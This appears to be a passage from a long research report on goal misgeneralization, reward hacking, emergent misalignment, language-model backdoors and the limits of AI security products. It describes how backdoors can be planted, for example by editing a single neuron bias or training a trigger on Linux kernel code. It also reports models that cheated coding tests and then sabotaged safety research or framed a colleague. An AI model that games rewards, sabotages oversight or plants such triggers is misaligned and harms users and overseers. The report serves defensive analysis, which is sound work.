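The examples fit the intended goal of asking for whatever is missing, but they also fit the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The prompt told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables, but this was not enough. An example with nothing missing would probably have fixed the problem.

The variety missing from training can be harder to spot. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't make this mistake. To prevent it, a developer would have had to realize that the 25-step episodes were too short.

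### Situations that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training can rule out a proxy. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. Let $V(\pi,m)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns in maze $m$ under the true goal. They sort mazes as follows:

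- A maze is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the maze gives the mouse no reason to prefer one goal to the other.
- A maze is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy earns less than the best possible true reward by more than a set amount $C$.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over the training mazes. Because real training never finds the exact optimum, Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept any policy within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. They prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true reward there. This failure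 is therefore possible but not guaranteed.

The alternative is to minimize *regret*, the gap between what a policy earns in a maze and what the best policy would have earned there:

$$G(\pi,m)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',m)-V(\pi,m)$$

Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Of 1,000 training mazes, 995 have the cheese in the corner and 5 have it elsewhere, so $\alpha=0.005$. In deployment, 90% of mazes have the cheese outside the corner. Training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon=0.01$ of the optimum.

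| Policy (invented numbers) | Average reward in training | Largest regret in any maze | Average reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the corner | 0.995 | 1 | 0.1 |

The corner policy's average reward is only 0.005 short of perfect, so training that maximizes average reward may settle on it. But its largest regret is as high as any policy's can be, because it takes only one maze with the cheese elsewhere for the policy to fail completely.

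Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in deployment, whatever the mix of mazes. This holds because the mouse can see which maze it is in, so a single policy can be best in every maze, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum earns at most 0.01 less than the best possible reward in any maze. If the agent can't see everything relevant, the bound has to include the regret that no policy could avoid.

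Maximizing the lowest reward that a policy earns in any maze fails when some mazes are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every policy earns nothing there, so the worst case is the same whether the mouse's goal is the cheese or the corner. Regret in that maze is zero for both. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low when a level is too easy or can't be solved, and highest when it is hard but solvable.

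### How this resembles adversarial training

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) writes the objective as a game between the agent and a designer of levels. In the notation used here, with $M$ for the set of mazes the designer can build, it is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{m\in M}\;G(\pi,m)$$

This has the same structure as adversarial training on images, but the inner search covers whole situations instead of small changes to an input. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can't move the cheese to another part of the maze, so adversarial training on images would never have exposed the mouse's mistake.

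The right answer can also change. Slightly altering the pixels in a picture of a frog leaves its dataset label correct, but when the designer moves the cheese, the mouse has to go somewhere else and the training software must recompute the reward.

In principle, a search over situations could also cover prompt injection. If the designer of the shopping agent's practice checkout pages could write injections, the search would favor pages where the agent obeyed one, because those pages would have high regret. The search would miss a planted backdoor unless the designer happened to produce its trigger. These predictions follow from the formula, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested neither kind of attack.

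### What happened in the mazes

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three kinds of maze. The first was the maze with the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese normally sits on a dish, so the mouse may learn to look for the dish. In the third, *Keys and Chests*, the mouse is rewarded for opening chests with keys. Training mazes mostly have few keys and many chests, so the mouse can do well by just collecting keys. When there are many keys and few chests, a mouse that learned to do this wastes time on keys it doesn't need.

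They compared ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes with two methods that look for high regret. The more advanced one, ACCEL, repeats these steps:

1. Draw new mazes, estimate the current agent's regret in each, and keep those with the highest.
2. Train the agent on mazes from this collection and update the estimates.
3. Make random edits to those mazes, estimate the regret again, and keep any edited versions that score high.

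The simpler method, a form of *prioritized level replay*, leaves out the editing.

Ordinary training failed in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing, though 1% was enough with the dish. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these figures show that no single share is safe for every task. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did at lower shares. They worked by finding the rare mazes that expose the proxy and training on them far more often than those mazes would come up by chance.

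The main difficulty was estimating regret, which requires knowing the best possible reward. A program can calculate this exactly for mazes, but not for most real tasks. With exact values, ACCEL was robust in all three environments even when only one training maze in 100,000 was distinguishing. The researchers also tried a practical estimate, the highest reward the agent had ever earned in each maze. In Keys and Chests, this made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom earns a high reward by luck when there are few chests, so the estimate was too low and made the most useful mazes look unimportant.

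### What the method has to assume

The developer doesn't have to know the proxy or recognize which situations expose it. This is an advantage over auditing the data or the weights, where someone had to think of a second web address on the checkout page before they could look for the fault. But the training software still has to be able to create such a page. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one, so the search could not find any distinguishing mazes when $\alpha$ was zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could make this change, ACCEL was able to prevent the failure even with $\alpha$ at zero.

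The reward also has to be right in unusual situations. If the shopping agent is rewarded for any completed order, sending the address to an advertiser doesn't reduce its reward, and its regret on that page is zero. A reward that is wrong in rare cases could even do harm, because the search would concentrate training on those cases.

If the developer can't create a situation that distinguishes the intended goal from the faulty one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other methods, such as having the agent recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert. An action filter that approves only the seller's server would also stop the leak, but the agent would keep its faulty goal.

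### An old goal can survive new training

A developer who discovers a misgeneralized goal after deployment may try to correct it with further training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to doubt that this will fully work. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

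The agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color. Agents also continued to value features they had learned to value in the first stage throughout the second, even when the new goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new feature.

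Brown and Young explain this with a model of how training changes the value of each feature. Let $w$ list these values, and let $\phi$ contain a 1 for each feature the current goal has and a 0 for the rest. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, training raises the goal's total value to a fixed level $v^*$:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{v^*-\phi\cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

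If $v^*=2$ (an invented number) and every value starts at zero, training on a red cross gives "cross" and "red" a value of 1 each. A black cross is then worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 each to "cross" and "black". The agent now values a red cross at 2.5 and a black cross at 2, so it would still prefer the red one, although its latest training rewarded only black ones.

The full model predicted the agents' choices well. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of those with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. They used one type of network and ran each agent's training only once.

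Their results suggest that adding pages with a second web address to the shopping agent's later training could leave some of the old preference intact, though they did not try to repair a misgeneralized goal. In CoinRun, by contrast, the varied levels were part of training from the start.

### When training on one task ruins another

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which training on correct answers in one context destroys performance on the same questions in another. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each question in a multiple-choice science set, then fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each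 character about half the time.

Next, they applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names:

| Label on the questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after training on A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 |

The model now almost always answered as Alice. Training on B had the opposite effect. The questions were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. The gain on A did not come from a new skill either, because the original model had scored 0.65 before anyone gave it two characters.

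Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of fixed policies $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$ that sum to one. If policy $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ in training and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, each step of training moves the score that determines $w_i$ in proportion to

$$w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and Alice earns 0.6 on label A while Bob earns nothing. Then $\bar r$ is 0.3, Alice's score rises in proportion to 0.15, and Bob's falls by the same amount. This continues until only Alice remains, regardless of how either character behaves under label B.

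The result closely resembles a backdoor because a short string in the prompt switches the model from helping to refusing. In *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger was already set and safety training failed to remove the behavior, but here the later training determined which label would cause the failure. The experiment shows that benign training can have this effect on a model that already has both conditional behaviors. The researchers built those behaviors in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a mixture.

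In another experiment, the labels were years, and each character answered questions up to a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions brought out the character with the 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 questions brought out the one with the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole, because a developer who retrains after each failure would always be a year behind. The result is largely due to the experiment's design, since none of the characters could answer questions from 2027.

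### Reward hacking and what it can spread to

*Reward hacking* is a different failure, a form of the specification gaming described at the start. For example, a model may pass a programming test without solving the problem. One way to tell the two failures apart is to score the bad behavior with the training reward. Reward hacking scores well, whereas the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores nothing.

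The two become harder to separate when a model that learned to cheat on code also starts behaving badly elsewhere, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The faulty reward encouraged the cheating but not the other behavior. The best-known evidence from realistic training is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, and the models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

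Later attempts with openly available models had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) tested four models at the UK AI Security Institute. Telling the models about possible cheats led all four to use them in training, even though the prompt asked them not to. One model with 7 billion weights then framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials on one test, but its average rate of misbehavior across six tests was only 12.8%. The largest model, with 120 billion weights, barely changed when the prompt described the cheats.

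Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer effect with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that rewarded cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Closing the loopholes in the scoring was the most direct remedy. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, also worked. The model still cheated, but it scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models, so the method may not work everywhere.

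Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same lesson before the coding tasks, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model's answers came to reflect this view, even when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents (scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). Its answers alone would therefore have misled a developer about the effect of the documents.

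### A trigger that nobody planted

Some remedies for emergent misalignment leave behind something much like a backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, so the model was imitating bad examples rather than reward hacking. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned even when insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture.

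The cue can be a subject instead of a format. The researchers trained another model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave harmless answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations did not fully remove the effect in the models trained on insecure code. When models were trained with an inoculation prompt, that prompt or a harmless one with similar wording could bring the bad behavior back. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning.

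A trigger that arose without an attacker is easier to search for than a planted backdoor, because its cues come from the training data. Developers can write test questions that imitate the format and subject of any examples they suspect. This doesn't help with bad examples they never noticed, such as a few poisoned recipes in a very large collection.

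## What do security products cover, and where do their claims blur the failures?

Security products cover malicious code in model files, some backdoors, prompt injections that resemble known ones, and actions that break a written rule. Vendors blur the distinctions between failures mainly by using the same word, such as "poisoning" or "hijacking", for attacks that need different defenses. None of the products discussed here is designed to detect a misgeneralized goal, although a tool that restricts an agent's actions can limit the harm from one.

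### How NIST and OWASP sort the failures

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, which separates them by stage. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker changes the data, labels, weights or training code. *Evasion*, NIST's term for adversarial inputs to models that classify or predict, happens after deployment. For models that generate text, the taxonomy replaces evasion with two kinds of prompt attack, in which the attacker either writes to the model directly or plants text in something it reads.

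The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. It lists both backdoors and prompt injection under integrity violations, where the attacker makes a system work against its intended objectives, and under privacy. A product marketed as protecting privacy could therefore address both attacks or only one.

Misgeneralized goals fall outside the taxonomy, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker. Their index has an entry called "Misaligned Outputs", but the index is a list of attacks. The taxonomy sets no legal standard, and vendors can choose whether to use its terms.

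OWASP, a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the August 2026 edition, the list separates the attacks as follows:

| Failure | NIST taxonomy | OWASP list for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Data, model and backdoor poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning (5th), with some overlap with Supply Chain (4th) |
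| Adversarial input | Evasion, direct prompting, indirect prompt injection | Prompt Injection (1st) |
| Misgeneralized goal | Out of scope | No entry |

OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly than this report does. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it happens when input from "a legitimate user" or an attacker changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. Read literally, that includes a customer who accidentally types a backdoor's trigger. The 2026 entry also covers instructions hidden in images, but it is unclear where a product photo with slightly shifted colors would belong on the list, since it contains no instruction.

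Two other entries come close to covering misgeneralized goals. *Excessive Agency*, which rose from sixth place to third, concerns agents with too much power to act, so it addresses the damage such a goal can do rather than its cause. *Misinformation* includes wrong answers that lead to wrong actions. In Invicti's example, an assistant gets a fact wrong by reporting a software flaw that doesn't exist, but the misgeneralized shopping agent can read the page correctly and still send the address to the wrong server.

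OWASP has a separate list of risks for agents, which includes goal hijacking, memory poisoning and rogue agents, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Goal hijacking implies an attacker, so "rogue agents" is the closest of these names to describing a goal that went wrong without one.

### What the incident data can show

For its 2026 list, OWASP gave a practitioner vote three-quarters of the weight and incident data one-quarter. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incident data alone.

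OWASP attributes the low counts to a "defense effect": developers work hard against injections, so fewer successful ones reach the databases. Invicti goes further and says that low counts "mean the defenses are working". The data can't establish that, because weak reporting would produce the same low counts. A vulnerability database mainly records flaws in particular software, so a web page that fools a shopping agent once may never appear there, whether or not anyone has a good defense.

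Vendors also have an interest in how OWASP describes the risks. In September, OWASP (2026) announced four new corporate sponsors and a directory of AI security products. The directory has sections for generative AI, agents and *red teaming* (attacking a system to test it). A buyer looking there for protection against backdoors would still have to work out which products address them.

### Four types of product

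| Type | What it examines | What it can catch | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-file scanner | Code, metadata and extra data in the file | Malware and tampered settings | Any behavior stored in the weights |
| Learned-backdoor scanner | The weights, or what the model produces in tests | Some backdoors | Injections, misgeneralized goals and other backdoors |
| Prompt and response filter | Text on its way into or out of the model | Injections similar to known ones, and some triggers | New injections and triggers that look ordinary |
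| Agent permission tool | Proposed actions and network traffic | Forbidden actions, whatever their cause | Harmful actions that the rules permit |

A company may sell several of these together, but evidence that one works doesn't show that the others do.

### Why a file scan can't clear the weights

A model file can contain code or settings as well as weights. In some formats, loading the file runs code on the user's computer, and a scanner can look for suspicious instructions or known malware. The weights are numbers that the computer multiplies and adds but never runs as instructions, so they contain no malicious code for a scanner to find.

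A single invented neuron shows how little has to change. Suppose it computes

$$h=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-b)$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the prompt gives a date in 2027, $x_2$ is 1 if the agent is about to run a command, and each is 0 otherwise. With $b=2$, the neuron never activates. If an attacker changes $b$ to 1, it activates exactly when both conditions hold, and the next layer can use that signal to make the attacker's command the most likely output. The new file has the same size and format as the old one and differs in one number.

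Microsoft researchers demonstrated a real version of this in November 2026. Their technique, Lazarus, changed fewer than ten dormant neurons, without retraining, so that an agent would output an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. The trigger could be a change of date during a routine task (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

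*Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, written by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro, similarly describes backdoored models as "nearly invisible" to code review, automated code analysis and lists of software components. This claim is well supported, since none of those checks tests what the weights do.

File scanners are still useful against the attacks they are built for. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models. In the main campaign, the attacker appended a hidden program for controlling Windows computers to the model file. The attacker later changed the *chat template*, the text processing that the software applies to every prompt, so the model would print the command for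 unpacking the program.

This attack does not change the weights. The template acts like a prompt injection present in every conversation, and a user can remove it by replacing the template. The "victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads, and a download infects nobody until a person or an agent runs the command. The five models are only the ones this scan could recognize. They are so rare that a scanner wrongly flagging 0.01% of repositories would have raised about 330 false alarms alongside them.

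In its February 2026 announcement, Microsoft distinguishes malware from learned backdoors and uses "model poisoning" only for behavior in the weights. Microsoft says it scans "high-visibility models" on its own platform for malware, which doesn't cover every adapter a developer might download. NIST's taxonomy is less strict, since Vassilev and colleagues, when explaining model poisoning, also mention malicious code that a supplier adds to a model.

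### Claims about learned backdoors

Microsoft makes unusually narrow claims for its February scanner and warns customers not to treat it as a "silver bullet". Besides the limits described earlier, the company says the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert for *fingerprinting*, which lets them recognize their own model by its response to a secret prompt. Microsoft had not tried the scanner on models that also read images, so the tests don't cover a shopping agent that works from screenshots.

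Microsoft's November advice concerns a different kind of backdoor. Its *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the research on edited neurons. According to Pogorelec, the company recommends comparing every version of a model with the original, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly while an implant makes large changes to a few sets of weights. Microsoft's researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look. Pogorelec gives no detection rate or false positive rate for the agents, and quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt" that a model is safe.

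This comparison probably detects less than the title suggests. The original sleeper agents learned their behavior through training, which changes weights broadly, so a check for a few large edits could easily miss them. The comparison also requires a trustworthy original model.

The same month, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presented a two-stage method for finding backdoored adapters before deployment, meant to "protect model supply chains". CrowdStrike specifies both the failure the method addresses and when it applies, which many vendors don't do. The claim doesn't cover prompt injection, and a model using an adapter that passes can still follow instructions on a malicious product page.

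A buyer would need the combined error rates of the two stages. Suppose the second stage rechecks only what the first one flags, and each stage alone catches 95% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If their errors are independent, the two together catch about 90% and wrongly flag 0.25%, so the second check removes most of the false alarms but also misses some backdoors that the first one caught. If both stages make the same mistakes, the second barely changes either rate.

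A published scan for the same problem shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines an adapter's weights without running the model. It uses the *singular values* $\sigma_k$, the same sizes of change that Watch the Weights calculates. One way to measure how evenly the change is spread over the different directions is the entropy

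$$E=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

With four equal values, the entropy $E$ is about 1.39. If one value makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, $E$ falls to about 0.17. The scan combines entropy with similar statistics and flags adapters that look unlike normal ones.

The scan achieved 97% detection accuracy, with less than 2% false positives, on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for one 3-billion-weight model. If the accuracy figure covers all 500 adapters, the scan made 15 mistakes. At most seven were false positives, so it missed at least eight of the 100 poisoned adapters. A scan that called every adapter clean would have been 80% accurate.

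These are good results, but one in five of the adapters tested was poisoned. If only 100 out of 100,000 were, a scan that caught 92% of the poisoned adapters and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones would raise about 2,000 false alarms and 92 correct ones. The results also come from a single base model, so a buyer who uses a different one would need new tests.

### Claims about filters and permissions

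In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026) connects the OWASP list to an AI firewall sold by Akamai, an internet services company. Meiri argues that attackers increasingly probe a system's tools and limits before attacking, so "early detection of probing behavior" is critical to stopping them.

That may help against someone who experiments on the live service. But a dishonest seller could test product descriptions on their own copy of an agent and put only the finished injection online. Someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and doesn't need to probe, and when a model has a misgeneralized goal, there is no attacker to detect.

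Nasr and colleagues defeated several commercial filters with adaptive attacks that were a harder test than most vendors' own examples. Those attacks were injections and jailbreaks, so they don't show how the filters would handle a backdoor trigger. Boisvert and colleagues tried guard models on poisoned training traces, and most did poorly.

Red Hat, which sells software for running applications on groups of servers, makes a broader claim. Its *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces an attack in which a backdoored adapter makes a model secretly transfer data while writing a normal reply. It then explains how three of the company's products "close the doors".

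The demonstration ran on one local graphics card, and the tool that supposedly sent the data only added a line to a file. That was a responsible way to show that the backdoor works, but no data crossed a network, so the demonstration didn't test the claim that a network rule would have stopped the transfer. The claim is still plausible for this attack, since a limit on where a server can send data works whatever causes the leak.

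It is less plausible for backdoors that misuse a permitted action. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company AISLE trained models to repair flaws in code. On most projects the models made only the repair, but on code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added one line that printed "Hacked".

There is no trigger phrase to search for, because the models recognize the kernel from its file paths and coding style. The researcher trained them on other operating-system kernels as well, so that they would not react to those. This backdoor would probably get past all four types of product:

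- A file scanner would find no malicious code, because the behavior is in the weights.
- Microsoft's February scanner looks for short strings that set off a backdoor, and here the trigger is spread over a whole project.
- A prompt filter would see a normal request to repair code.
- A permission tool would let the agent edit the file, since that is its job.

These comparisons follow from how the products work; AISLE did not run them. A programmer who read the change would notice the word "Hacked", but an attacker could insert a subtle security flaw instead.

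Microsoft's advice on Lazarus also includes limits on what agents may do. Pogorelec lists minimal permissions, isolated environments for code that agents write, restricted outgoing traffic and human approval for high-impact actions. OWASP has accepted a donated *Agent Control Standard* meant to help enforce such limits at run time. These measures are the most likely to work against all three failures, but each needs a rule that forbids the harmful act. For injections, earlier tests of CaMeL and Progent suggest that such measures can work.

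### One word for several attacks

"Poisoning" causes the most confusion, because vendors and standards bodies use it for attacks on quite different parts of a system:

| Who uses the word | What the attacker changes | Do the model's weights change? | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, "model poisoning" | The model's learned behavior | Yes | Repairing or replacing the model |
| OWASP's agent list, "memory poisoning" | Notes that an agent keeps between sessions | No | Deleting the notes |
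| Düzgün, "chat template poisoning" | The template applied to each prompt | No | Replacing the template |

OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language models also uses "poisoning" loosely. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* includes tampering with "embedding data", which can mean documents that an application stores as lists of numbers and looks up while answering. Reading a tampered document doesn't change the model's weights.

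OWASP's two current lists use different names for what may be the same attack. A malicious instruction written into an agent's stored memory falls under prompt injection in the list for language models and under memory poisoning in the list for agents. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a separate guide, avoids some of this confusion because it groups attacks on data and training tools by when they happen.

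*When AI Models Become the Supply Chain Attack* (Mehta, 2026) groups model poisoning with "malicious context" as threats that undermine AI "from the inside", although malicious context reaches the model from outside, while it is running. A buyer who treats both as one threat might pay for a scan of the weights and expect it to stop the model from following a malicious instruction on a web page.

Descriptions of the damage can mislead in the same way. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model versions can lead coding agents to "remote code execution", meaning that an attacker can run programs on someone else's computer. Malware in a model file can have the same result when a user loads the file. In a poisoned agent, however, the dangerous command comes from what the model learned, so a clean malware scan doesn't rule it out. The paper's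 subtitle uses "hijack" for these attacks on coding agents, and Düzgün uses the same verb for a campaign that distributed malicious model files.

Vendors also present detection as though it were prevention. CrowdStrike's method can find a backdoored adapter, but it protects a supply chain only if the flagged adapter isn't used. The gap between detection and prevention is wider at run time, when a filter can correctly raise an alarm but only after the shopping agent has posted a customer's home address.

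### What a buyer should ask

1. **Which failure does the product address?** A useful answer describes an attack, for example "a trigger phrase planted during fine-tuning". "AI threats" or "poisoning" could mean almost anything. A buyer who also worries about misgeneralized goals should ask which harmful actions the product would block if there were no attacker.
2. **At which stage does it work, and what happens after an alarm?** The vendor should say whether the product examines data, a finished model, an input or an action. It should also say whether the software blocks the action automatically or only reports it, and how long that takes.
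3. **What access does it need?** A comparison of weights requires the original model, and Microsoft's February scanner requires the model's files. Neither helps a company that rents a model through an online service. A filter on text may work there, but it can't inspect the weights.
4. **Which adaptive attacks did the testers try?** They should have known how the product works and had many chances to revise each attack. For a backdoor scanner, that means planting backdoors designed to evade it. The buyer should also ask who ran the tests, and whether they used the product's current version.
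5. **What are the true and false positive rates on normal data?** Both rates should come from the same settings and from material like the buyer's own. A filter tested on general conversation may raise far more false alarms on customer service records, for example. The buyer should then multiply the false positive rate by the number of requests or models they expect to check. At 2%, a service that handles a million requests a day would have to deal with about 20,000 false alarms every day.
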